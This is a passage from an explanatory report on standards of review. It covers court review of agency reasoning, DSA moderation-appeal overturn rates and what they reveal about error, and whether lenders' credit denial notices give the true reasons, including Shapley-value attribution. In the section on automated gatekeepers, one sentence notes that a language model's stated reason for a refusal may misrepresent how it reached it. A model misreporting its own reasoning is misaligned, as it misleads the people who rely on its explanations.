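The choice of standard can decide a case. Suppose a platform bans calls for violence against a named person, "except obvious jokes". During an argument over a flooded park, a user posts that someone should throw the mayor in the pond. Of the 40 replies, 37 joke along and three ask where the mayor will be on Saturday. The moderator removes the post and writes that the exception covers only jokes every reader would recognize, and that three readers took this one seriously. The user appeals to a reviewer who thinks "obvious"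 means obvious to most readers.

The table gives the outcome under five standards, ordered roughly from strictest to most lenient. The last column shows the result if the moderator's note had mentioned the three replies but not the exception.

| Standard | What the reviewer asks | Full note | Note omits the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh decision | What would I decide, looking at everything again? | Restored | Restored |
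| Correctness | What does the rule really mean? | Restored | Restored |
| Reasonableness | Do the reasons justify the result, given the rule and the facts? | Stays down | Sent back |
| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person accept the moderator's findings of fact on this evidence? | Stays down | Stays down |
| Arbitrary and capricious | Did the moderator consider what mattered and connect the facts to the result? | Stays down | Sent back |

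With the full note, a reviewer restores the post under the correctness standard but leaves it down under reasonableness. Both readings of "obvious" are defensible, but correctness requires the reviewer to choose the better one, while reasonableness requires only that the moderator's reading be defensible.

A fresh decision differs from review for correctness when someone disputes the facts. Suppose the reviewer agrees with the moderator about what "obvious" means, but the user now shows that the three worrying replies came from friends who were joking too. A reviewer making a fresh decision can use this evidence to restore the post, but a reviewer who can correct only the reading of the rule must accept the moderator's finding that three people took the post seriously.

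The substantial evidence standard would help the user if all 40 replies were obviously jokes, because nothing would then support the moderator's finding. It wouldn't help if the moderator forgot the exception, since that isn't a mistake about the facts. The arbitrary-and-capricious standard covers that omission, even though it is supposed to be the most lenient of the five. The standards come from two countries and apply to different parts of a decision, so their ranking by leniency is only approximate.

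Anyone who reads an overturn rate needs to know which standard the reviewers used, because the same moderation decisions can produce very different rates. If the reviewer in this example decided 1,000 identical appeals afresh, the overturn rate would be 100%. It would be zero if the reviewer asked only whether each removal was reasonable.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

American courts have recently begun to review one part of an agency's decision, its interpretation of the statute, more strictly. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any permissible reading by the agency in charge, even if the judges preferred another. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted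 it around the time the law passed and has kept to it since.

If the platform were a federal agency and "except obvious jokes" were part of a statute, a court before 2024 might have accepted the moderator's reading as permissible. Now the court would choose the best reading, and the post would go back up if the judges agreed with the reviewer in the example. A Canadian court would still presume that the standard of review is reasonableness.

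*Loper Bright* kept deferential review for agencies' policy choices and findings of fact. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) therefore warns against overstating the change. Congress can also give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then decide the limits of that discretion and check that the agency's decision within them was reasoned. The Court cited the airbag case as authority for that check, so that case's tests remain in force.

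### Boilerplate and better prose

A reviewer who judges reasons could reject any note that would fit every removal equally well. This would address the obvious objection that a moderator could paste the same sentence under every removal. The Court applied a similar standard in the airbag case, where lawyers argued that "substantial uncertainty" about the benefits was enough to justify the repeal. It accepted that agencies often have to act without conclusive data, but held that they must explain the evidence and not just cite uncertainty.

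Judging reasons only works if the reviewer can see the internal records behind the decision. Ross's memo was specific and carefully argued, and five justices found it reasonable. The problem showed up in the internal documents, and an auditor who had read only the memo would have passed it.

Justice Black also objected in his *Chenery* dissent that the Court could make the SEC use "more words", but that these would hardly make its purpose any clearer. He was partly right. The SEC took no new evidence when the case came back, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, and in 1945 it reached the same result. It now explained that managers in charge of a reorganization can influence the share price and shape the plan, so buying shares gives them a conflict of interest whether or not they misuse their position. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order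 in 1947, in an opinion by Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent.

The airbag case ended differently. The Secretary of Transportation adopted a new rule that required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in from September 1986, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. But NHTSA's critics didn't get an airbags-only rule, because manufacturers could still choose automatic belts, according to another of the department's briefs.

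The census ruling also left Ross free to try again with a better explanation. But SCOTUSblog reported that the government had told the justices it needed to finalize the questionnaire by the end of that month. The census went ahead without the question, and the deadline may have mattered as much as the ruling.

We can't tell from three famous cases how often a second look changes the result. Even if the result stays the same, a better reason can be useful in the next case. The SEC based its first order on a legal rule that didn't exist, but in its second it explained why it was dangerous for managers to trade during a reorganization. The Oversight Board's reason for removing the child marriage video was also useful for later cases, because ordinary moderators could apply it. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, researchers have been able to test the separate question of whether reviewing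 reasons makes later decisions more accurate.

Some lawyers also think the ban on later reasons goes too far. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that relying on them is sometimes sensible, and that the mistake in 1943 was to make the ban categorical. An auditor can take a middle position. If a platform finds a valid ground for a removal after the user complains, the post can stay down, but the auditor should still record that the original reason was wrong, because the error is evidence about how the system works. The auditor should also check the new ground, which may be no better than the first, as in the Colombian cartoon case.

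### Few cases, large decisions

Courts review very few decisions, and only when somebody sues, so nobody could calculate an agency's error rate from its court cases. For routine decisions, an auditor can instead estimate how often the reasons are unsound by judging the reasons in a random sample of cases.

A single case can still matter a great deal if the decision under review has wide enough effects. The decision in the airbag case affected every new car in the country, and the one in the census case affected every household. The earlier platform decisions that concern Douek, such as where to set a classifier's threshold, also have wide effects. A reviewer could ask what evidence the platform had, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them.

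Her criticism of case-by-case review is therefore strongest against reviewing individual posts. It gives auditors little cause to stop judging reasons, though it is a good argument for starting with the decisions that affect the most people.

### What carries over to automated gatekeepers

The tests from the airbag case apply fairly well to automated gatekeepers. An auditor can check whether a credit model relies on a factor that the law forbids, or whether a moderation classifier ignores an exception in the rules. But a classifier "considers" information only in the sense that the information affects its output, which a counterfactual test can reveal.

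The rule against later reasons also applies to automated decisions, provided that the system records enough at the time. For an automated removal, the record might include the post, the rule then in force, the model version, its score and the threshold. An explanation that a company generates only after the user complains resembles the lawyers' arguments for the airbag repeal. It could be a good argument, but nothing shows that it played any part in the decision. A reason that a language model writes when it refuses at least dates from the decision, but it may still misrepresent how the model reached it.

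Other parts of judicial review depend on a human author. The evidence against Ross showed who had contacted whom, in what order, and what his staff were trying to do, and a classifier leaves no such record. But an auditor can rerun a loan decision without the lender's stated reason to see whether the outcome changes, while no court could test whether Ross would still have added the citizenship question without the Justice Department's letter. Courts are also reluctant to probe officials' motives out of respect for another branch of government. That concern doesn't apply to a classifier, though companies may have their own grounds for resisting inspection, such as trade secrets.

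The SEC's members could reconsider a decision that a court sent back, but a classifier that receives the same post again will normally give the same answer until somebody changes the model, the threshold or the rule. The case therefore has to reach a person who can make that change and is required to respond.

Reviewers can correct some faulty decisions without sending them back to the original decision-maker. Facebook's rules settled the breast cancer case, so a reviewer could restore the post, much as an appeals court corrects a trial judge's legal mistake. Other rules leave room for judgment about how much risk to accept, as with Anthropic's intentionally broad blocks on Fable 5. There, an auditor following the airbag case would start by asking whether Anthropic had considered a narrower filter and, if so, what evidence led it to reject that option, rather than by choosing a better threshold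 for the company.

Judges can ask such questions because they receive a record of what the agency knew and did, which the entries in the EU's database don't provide.

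## What overturned content moderation appeals reveal about error

An appeal can give a reviewer the post itself and the user's objection, neither of which is in the EU's database of moderation decisions. Article 20 of the DSA requires a platform to review its own decision when a user complains. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. People who reported someone else's post can also use both routes if the platform leaves the post up.

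Users win a large share of these appeals. That share depends partly on who appeals and on what the platform lets the reviewer see, so it should not be read as the platform's error rate.

### What each reviewer sees

In an internal appeal, the platform reviews its own decision. It should already have the post, the thread around it and the account's history, but *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that some platforms have trouble finding all this in their own systems. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin.

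A dispute body starts with what the user sends and has to ask the platform for the rest. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, users don't have to try the internal appeal first. Some of these cases have therefore had no earlier review. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays all the fees if it loses. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the outcome doesn't bind either of them.

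Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the Dublin-based body reviews appeals. The center asks the platform for the disputed content, then decides for itself whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions. It may therefore overturn a removal that a more deferential reviewer would let stand.

Platforms tend to send dispute bodies only the disputed item, which may not be enough, according to *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from the ODS Network, the dispute bodies' association. The comment "send them all home" means something different under a video of a losing football team than under a video of refugees. The network wants platforms to supply everything the user saw, including the thread and the original video. Platforms say they are unsure whether EU privacy law gives them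 a legal basis to do so.

### Five published rates

The most widely available figure comes from the European Commission's press release *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), which covers internal appeals since the DSA took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the internal complaints in very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The other rates in the table come from dispute bodies.

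| Decisions reversed | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 165 million decisions that users appealed inside platforms | DSA's start to February 2026 |
| 39.1% | 45.3 million internal complaints with a reported outcome | July to December 2025 |
| 52% | Closed disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, at all dispute bodies | January to June 2025 |
| 84.4% | Concluded proceedings at User Rights | 2025 |
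| 70% | 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech, reviewed by Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 |

The last figure, 70%, is the easiest to misread because it covers only posts that somebody reported, the platform left up and somebody then disputed. It leaves out every hateful post that the platforms removed without a dispute, so it does not by itself support the claim by Davies (2026), covering the report for Euronews, that platforms are "systematically failing" to enforce their own hate speech policies. When Appeals Centre Europe reviewed posts that platforms had removed as hate speech, it overturned 35 of 77 decisions, or 45%.

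Maynard calls the internal reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". By that measure, the online retailer SHEIN, which reversed 93.5% of the decisions its users contested, would be almost ten times as error-prone as YouTube, which reversed 9.6%.

### Why the worse platform can have the lower rate

Suppose platforms X and Y each remove a million posts. 2% of X's removals are mistakes, compared with 10% of Y's. On both platforms, 1% of users appeal when the removal was correct. X makes appealing easy, so 20% of users appeal when the removal was wrong. Y hides the appeal button, so only 2% do. Reviewers on both platforms decide every appeal correctly.

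| | Platform X | Platform Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 20% × 20,000 = 4,000 | 2% × 100,000 = 2,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 1% × 980,000 = 9,800 | 1% × 900,000 = 9,000 |
| Overturn rate | 4,000/13,800 = 29% | 2,000/11,000 = 18% |
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Y makes five times as many mistakes as X but has a lower overturn rate. Y still looks better even if we divide reversals by all removals.

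TikTok says it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. By Maynard's count, it reversed 46.2% of the decisions that EU users contested in the second half of that year. The figures cover different content and regions, but both could be accurate even for the same set of removals, because only the second is limited to contested decisions. If TikTok was right to restore those videos, the share it restored is a minimum for its error rate, since wrongly removed videos that nobody contested stay down.

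The relation between the two rates is simplest in odds, meaning the number of wrong removals for each correct one, or of overturned appeals for each one upheld:

- Odds of overturn = odds of error × (appeal rate after wrong removals ÷ appeal rate after correct removals)

For X, the odds of error are 2/98 and the ratio of appeal rates is 20. That gives about 0.41 overturned appeals for each one upheld, or 29%. To work backward from an overturn rate to an error rate, an auditor needs the ratio, and none of the published figures includes it. If the Commission's 30% came from a single platform with perfect reviewers, it would fit any of these error rates:

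| Users appeal wrong removals | Error rate |
|---|---|
| As often as correct ones | 30% |
| 2 times as often | 18% |
| 5 times as often | 8% |
| 20 times as often | 2% |
| 50 times as often | Under 1% |

Reviewers also make mistakes, and the overturn rate can hide those too. If X's reviewers reversed 80% of the wrong removals they reviewed and 10% of the correct ones, they would decide 1,780 appeals wrongly, but X's overturn rate would be 30%, almost the same as with perfect reviewers.

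An auditor can prevent users' decisions about whether to appeal from affecting the result by sending the same reviewers a random sample of all removals, including those that nobody appealed. The reviewers' own mistakes would still affect the result.

### Who gets as far as a reviewer

Platforms also make appeals harder than they need to be. The ODS Network describes one that puts information about dispute bodies behind a link labeled "Information for people in the EU". HateAid (2025), a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, found that missing reference numbers and, in some cases, missing complaint procedures make it nearly impossible for users to follow up on decisions. By KPMG's count, 43% of the DSA audit reports for 2024/2025 gave a negative opinion on whether platforms promptly tell people who report content what was decided and how to contest it.

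Platforms can also block people who complain too much. Maynard found that YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in six months. If those complaints were hopeless, blocking similar ones would raise YouTube's reversal rate even if its moderation didn't change.

Some cases fail because the restriction expires before the dispute is resolved. In one of the ODS Network's examples, a user wrote about a candidate on November 25, six days before an election. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on December 3, after the election. It then refused to deal with the dispute body because the restriction had expired. A platform could avoid outside review of many decisions by keeping its restrictions short.

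A few persistent complainants can shape a dispute body's results. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,000 disputes from three organizations that campaign against hate speech, nearly half of all the leave-up decisions it reviewed. It overturned the platforms in 68% of these cases. Because these groups look for hateful posts that platforms have missed, the overturn rate shows that they are good at finding them, but it doesn't measure the share of hateful posts that platforms miss.

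### Winning by default

If a platform doesn't provide the content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may issue a default decision in the user's favor without judging the platform's decision. If the post is still online, it can review the content using the link the user provided.

In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe issued 7,378 default decisions, 72% of its total. In the cases it reviewed, it overturned the platform 1,714 times and upheld it 1,193 times, an overturn rate of 59%. Counting the defaults as overturned decisions would raise the rate to 88%. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) included defaults in its headline figure, which was that more than three-quarters of its decisions had gone against the platforms. RTÉ reported that about two-thirds of those were defaults.

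The gap is widest for suspended accounts. Users sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and over 5,000 were within its scope. It received the content it needed in fewer than 150 of those cases, and overturned the platform's decision in 35% of that smaller group. Subtracting the defaults for other kinds of dispute from the total leaves roughly 5,000 for suspensions. Counting these as overturned decisions would raise the overturn rate from 35% to about 98%.

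Neither percentage is a good estimate of the share of suspensions that were wrong. A default is not evidence of whether the user broke the rules. The reviewed cases are a poor sample because they include only those for which the platform found and sent the content. If platforms keep better records of well-founded suspensions, 35% is too low.

Platforms give several reasons for sending nothing. Sometimes they say they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied the agreed details. They also argue that they suspended an account for the user's "behaviour" rather than for any post, which would put the dispute outside Article 21. The ODS Network accepts this argument when someone logs in from a blocked device, but not when someone is suspended after several posts that broke the rules, because the platform made a separate decision about each post that a reviewer could check. The refusals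 the network reproduces are templates that don't identify a post or any evidence.

Data-sharing agreements can help. YouTube supplied no original content during the period of the first report, according to Courthouse News, but started to do so after finalizing such an agreement with Appeals Centre Europe.

The 84.4% at User Rights has a similar problem. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights decided 66% of disputes over restricted content on the basis of missing information when it expected the platform to send the content, almost all in the user's favor. In cases with a substantive legal review, the rate against platforms was lower, at 72.1%.

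Even that lower rate covers only a selected group of cases. User Rights first invites the platform to reconsider, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform then reversed itself. The share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. A platform that concedes its obvious mistakes early leaves the harder cases for reviewers, so they may overturn its decisions less often than those of a platform that concedes nothing, even if both moderate equally well.

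### What the reasons add

A decision can be overturned even when the moderator applied the rule correctly. The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) concerned two users in Syria who shared speeches by leaders of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) in late 2024, shortly before the armed group overthrew the Assad government. Meta lists HTS as a dangerous organization and removed both posts within minutes.

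The Board found that both posts broke Meta's rules on dangerous organizations and incitement to violence. A majority told Meta to restore them anyway. They thought people in a fast-moving war needed the information, and that sharing the speeches was unlikely to cause further harm. A minority disagreed because the posts passed on orders to kill and contained little that could help civilians stay safe.

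An auditor who used Meta's rules as ground truth would score both removals as correct, while one who used the overturn rate would count both as mistakes. Ordinary moderators could not have reached the Board's result, because only Meta's content policy team can make exceptions for newsworthy posts that break the rules. The team made just 32 such exceptions in the year to June 2024.

The case also exposed a rule that Meta had not published. In February 2025, after the HTS leader Ahmed al-Sharaa became Syria's interim president, Meta told its moderators to allow official statements he made as president. Users learned of this only when the Board announced the case. The error rate measured against Meta's internal guidance could have been zero even though users had no way of knowing what they were allowed to post.

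Judging reasons also lets auditors distinguish a wrong decision from a poorly explained one. In July 2025, User Rights ruled against TikTok for leaving up a video that called climate change a hoax, the Irish news site Gript reported. User Rights found that the video broke TikTok's misinformation policy, and that TikTok had not said enough about its fact-checking or justified its decision. TikTok's explanation could have been inadequate even if the video had complied with the policy, but a table of outcomes would show only one overturned decision.

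Other published decisions let readers see where reviewers might reasonably disagree. User Rights also ruled against TikTok over a video telling Syrians in Germany that it was "time to say goodbye". According to Gript, the reviewers found that the video broke the hate speech policy by implying that Syrian immigrants were collectively criminal and economically dependent. A reader who has seen the video can compare it with that reasoning and decide whether TikTok made a clear mistake or a defensible decision.

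### Whether platforms act on the decisions

User Rights measures how often the platform ends up handling the content as the reviewers recommended, including early concessions and cases in which the reviewers agreed with the platform. Eder and colleagues put the overall figure at 64.9%, but it was close to 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms.

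Appeals Centre Europe doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. Of the more than 1,000 decisions it sent to platforms in the three organizations' cases, it knows of only a handful that were carried out. It also reviewed 20 racist comments posted on Instagram around a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray and ruled against Meta on all of them, but several stayed up. Some users do get a result. For example, Facebook restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude about three months after the photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe.

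The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its recommendations about rules and systems aren't. In the Colombian cartoon case, once the Board took up one removal of the image, Meta reversed all the remaining ones, including those nobody had appealed. But Meta stopped the Board from disclosing how many removals there had been, so the public knows how many users appealed and won but not how many lost a post.

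### How much a few cases can prove

Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that individual rulings together provide evidence about the whole system by revealing recurring faults in moderation. He says cases from three organizations confirmed failures they had already raised with platforms. Hughes has an interest in the success of dispute bodies, but the cases do identify specific problems to investigate. One of the three organizations, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed disputes. Most of its cases involved hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all.

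The objection is that these cases are too few and too unusual to be representative. By Maynard's count, very large platforms reported 14,989 new out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Appeals Centre Europe also leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions, so someone else has to identify the pattern and its cause.

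The objection is right about frequency. DigiQ's results are good evidence that platforms miss some clear hate speech in Slovak, but estimating how much they miss would require a random sample of Slovak posts, including ones nobody reported. Even a thousand more disputes from digiQ could not replace that sample.

It has much less force when many decisions depend on the same faulty component. One case was enough to reveal the unpublished rule about al-Sharaa, because the rule applied to every moderator. A single wrong entry in Meta's image bank caused every removal of the cartoon. Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree before an image entered the bank, but the mistake got through anyway. Once the Board had found it, nobody needed an error rate to know that the image had to be removed from the bank.

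Appeals can therefore work well as an alarm. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company's response to the ruling, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of its teams were using and it expected more to adopt. When a few users win appeals over the same banned content, and wins are reasonably common compared with losses, the system stops acting on that content until someone reviews it again. This still depends on some users appealing, so it can miss mistakes on a platform like Y. Error rates for Meta's image banks would have helped outsiders check how many mistakes the alarm misses, but Meta declined to publish them.

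## Whether credit denial notices state the reasons that decided the case

Platforms explain their removals to the EU's database mostly by choosing from fixed lists. American lenders can also use a checklist to explain a credit denial, but they face a stricter legal test. The reasons in an adverse action notice, the letter a lender sends after a denial, must be the ones that decided the application.

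### What a lender has to tell the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an application to give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or fell short of the qualifying score. It must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally uses.

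The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of the regulation, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender has to name the factor that led to the denial even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". The factor doesn't have to be sensible, so a letter naming the car's age would be accurate even if the scorecard gave old cars fewer points on thin evidence.

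The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Congress seems to have expected slightly more detail. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, which expresses the hope that applicants would learn of, for example, "their short residence in the area". Most people can guess that "length of residence" means their residence was too short, but a label such as "credit use" is harder to interpret. An applicant who rarely uses her credit card can't tell whether she should use it more or less.

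The same legislative history gives two purposes for the notices. They are meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders know they must explain their decisions, and to show rejected applicants where their credit is weak. Both purposes depend on the notice stating the reasons that decided the case, and the second also depends on whether the applicant can act on them.

When a lender decides in stages, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage but an employee then rejects her, the letter must give the employee's reasons, even if the scorecard used the same factors. If her score instead falls in a gray band and an employee then rejects her, the reasons must come from both stages. Some lenders automatically reject applicants for a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, and the letter must then disclose that fact.

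Some letters list credit score factors as well as the lender's reasons for denial. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score but can't replace the lender's own reasons, so an auditor who checks only the score factors won't learn why the lender denied the application.

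### Two lawful rankings from one scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender's scorecard has two factors and a pass mark of 70. An applicant gets 20 points for credit use and 25 for length of credit history, for a total of 45, and the lender rejects her.

To find the principal reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The commentary describes two acceptable averages, one for all applicants and one for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

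- Shortfall = average points in the comparison group − the applicant's points

| | Credit use | Length of history | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 25 | |
| Average, all applicants | 35 | 36 | |
| Shortfall | 15 | 11 | Credit use |
| Average, applicants who just passed | 30 | 40 | |
| Shortfall | 10 | 15 | Length of history |

Both rankings are lawful, and the lender calculated both correctly from the same points. The rankings differ because, in this example, people who just passed tend to have longer histories and heavier credit use than applicants in general.

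If the letter lists both factors, changing the comparison group changes only their order. But a real scorecard may have a dozen factors, and the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so the comparison group can determine which reasons she sees. The rule against leaving out a principal reason doesn't settle which reasons the letter must list, because the lender uses the same comparison to identify the principal ones.

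Neither ranking shows what would have got her approved. Suppose credit use can earn up to 50 points. If she paid off her cards and got all 50, her total would rise to 75, five above the pass mark. A longer history might add as many points, but that would take years. A letter that lists length of history first is accurate, but it draws her attention to the factor she can't change.

### When factors interact

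This scorecard deducts the same number of points for heavy credit use whatever else is in an applicant's file. In a machine-learning model, heavy credit use may do no harm to someone with a long credit history but count strongly against someone with a short one. The CFPB acknowledged in an archived blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, that lenders might not know how to comply when a decision depends on "complex interrelationships" between factors.

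Suppose a model predicts the risk that an applicant will default, and the lender rejects anyone above 15%. Three things can raise the risk: high credit use, a short credit history and several recent applications for credit.

| Problems in the application | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| High credit use | 6% |
| Short history | 5% |
| Recent applications | 11% |
| High credit use and short history | 16% |
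| High credit use and recent applications | 13% |
| Short history and recent applications | 12% |
| All three | 23% |

High credit use adds two percentage points to the risk of an applicant with no other problem, and a short credit history adds one, but together they add 12. Recent applications add seven, whatever else is in the file.

An applicant with all three problems has a predicted risk of 23%, which is 19 percentage points higher than that of someone with none. The lender has to work out how much of the difference to attribute to each problem. It can add each problem on its own to a clean application, or remove each one on its own from hers.

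A third method uses Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The lender starts from the clean application and adds the three problems one at a time, noting how much the risk rises at each step. It repeats this for all six possible orders and averages the increases for each factor. High credit use, for example, adds two points in the three orders where it comes before short history and 11 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is 6.5.

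| Points of risk attributed to | High credit use | Short history | Recent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding each problem alone | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Taking each problem away | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Shapley values | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

The first and third methods put recent applications at the top, and the second puts them at the bottom. The rankings differ because the methods measure different things, and when factors interact, no single way of dividing the points among them is correct. Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the full 19 points, while the other two methods give totals of 10 and 28.

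Despite that advantage, Shapley values aren't a guide to what decided the case. The recent applications have the highest Shapley value, but without them this applicant's risk would have been 16%, and the lender would still have rejected her. Lower credit use would have reduced her risk to 12%, and a longer history would have reduced it to 13%. Either change alone would have got her approved.

Grouping factors can change the ranking too. A model may have hundreds of inputs, so a lender has to combine some of them to keep the letter readable. If this lender put credit use and length of history under the heading "credit record", their Shapley values would add up to 12 and the heading would rank above recent applications. The applicant would also learn less from the heading than from the two separate factors.

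In practice lenders can't try every order, because 20 factors can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Software instead samples the orders or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model. A result based on a small sample may change from one run to the next, so when two factors are nearly tied for the last place in the letter, the reason listed there may change too.

### Blaming a factor the model ignored

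To calculate a Shapley value, the lender also has to decide what to substitute for a factor that is left out, because a model normally needs a value for every input. Depending on this choice, the letter may list a factor that had no effect on the decision.

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for applicants whose college has a high default rate and 10% for everyone else. Each group contains half the applicants, so the average prediction is 15%. The lender also records whether an applicant's income is low, but the model doesn't use this. Nine in ten applicants from the high-default colleges have low incomes, compared with one in ten of the others.

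A model predicts a 20% chance of default, five percentage points above average, for an applicant who has a low income and comes from a college with a high default rate. One version of the Shapley method fills in missing features with values drawn from all applicants. It attributes all five points to the college and none to her income, which matches how the model works.

Another version fills gaps with values from applicants who resemble her in the features the method has already taken into account. If her low income is the only such feature, the method gives her a 90% chance of having gone to a high-default college, because 90% of low-income applicants did. The expected prediction is then 19%.

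- Points attributed to the college = average of (20 − 15) and (20 − 19) = 3
- Points attributed to income = average of (19 − 15) and (20 − 20) = 2

A lender that used this version could tell the applicant that low income was one of the main reasons for the denial. She might find a better-paid job, apply again and get the same prediction. The notice would also break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the system scored.

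The version that gets this example right draws each missing value from the whole pool, so it may run the model on people who can't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The training data included no one like that, so the model's prediction may be meaningless. For a denial letter, this is still the better risk to take, because an auditor can at least look for impossible combinations and exclude them.

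The commentary gives lenders little help with this. It allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two scorecard comparisons. But the two comparisons can give different results, and many machine-learning models have no separate points for each factor to compare. The CFPB noted in its blog post that the comparisons date from 1982 and that lenders might be unsure how to apply them to AI. It also said it wanted to explore how accurate explanation methods are, particularly for complex models.

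A lender could choose whichever method of explaining denials produces the least embarrassing reasons. An auditor should ask the lender to settle on a method, a comparison group and a grouping of factors before it sends any denial notices, and to use them for every applicant. This stops the lender from making these choices case by case, though they could still be wrong.

### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

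The CFPB took a firmer position on complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit even if their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. ABA Banking Journal (2022) quotes the agency's view that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". On this reading, a lender may not use a model to deny credit if it can't explain the model's denials.

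The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for denial and leave a space for others. A lender may use the list only if it contains the real reason. Otherwise, the lender has to change the form or write the reason in the space.

The circular also gave examples of reasons that are too vague. If a lender rejects an applicant because its model counts her profession against her, it probably can't write "insufficient projected income", even if it believes that people in her profession will earn too little. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops probably has to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop or the goods bought. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used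 their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency gave general reasons for withdrawing dozens of documents at once. It now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and it needed less guidance because it was cutting back its enforcement. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it might reissue some of the documents after a review.

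NCLC (2025) points out that none of these grounds concerns the content of any particular document, and that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations did not change. NCLC is plainly right on this point, though it writes for consumers' lawyers who would like to keep using the circulars' arguments. The circulars disclaimed any power to impose legal requirements. Much of the 2023 circular's guidance to lenders was quoted from Regulation B or its commentary, and the withdrawal did not affect either.

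| What the CFPB told lenders | Where it comes from | Withdrawn in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons must accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored | Official commentary | No |
| Ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough if it isn't the real one | Regulation B, appendix on sample forms | No |
| A lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references" | Regulation B, appendix on sample forms | No |
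| A model's complexity is no excuse for failing to give specific reasons | 2022 circular | Yes |
| "Insufficient projected income" is probably too vague if the model counted the applicant's profession | 2023 circular | Yes |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague if the lender counted where the customer shops | 2023 circular | Yes |

Withdrawing the circulars weakens the fourth row less than it appears to. The duty to give specific reasons covers denials in general, so a lender would need an exception for complex models, and the CFPB thought in 2022 that none existed. The withdrawal weakens the last two rows more, because people can reasonably disagree about how much detail "specific" requires. A court could still adopt the circular's reasoning if it were persuaded. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would have decided the question even if the circulars had stayed in place.

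The larger change is in who will enforce the rules. The CFPB announced that it would not prioritize action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce federal consumer finance law, and some of it allows private lawsuits. Massachusetts's allegation about Earnest's drop-down menu almost exactly matches the practice forbidden in the second row.

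### A different kind of explanation in EU law

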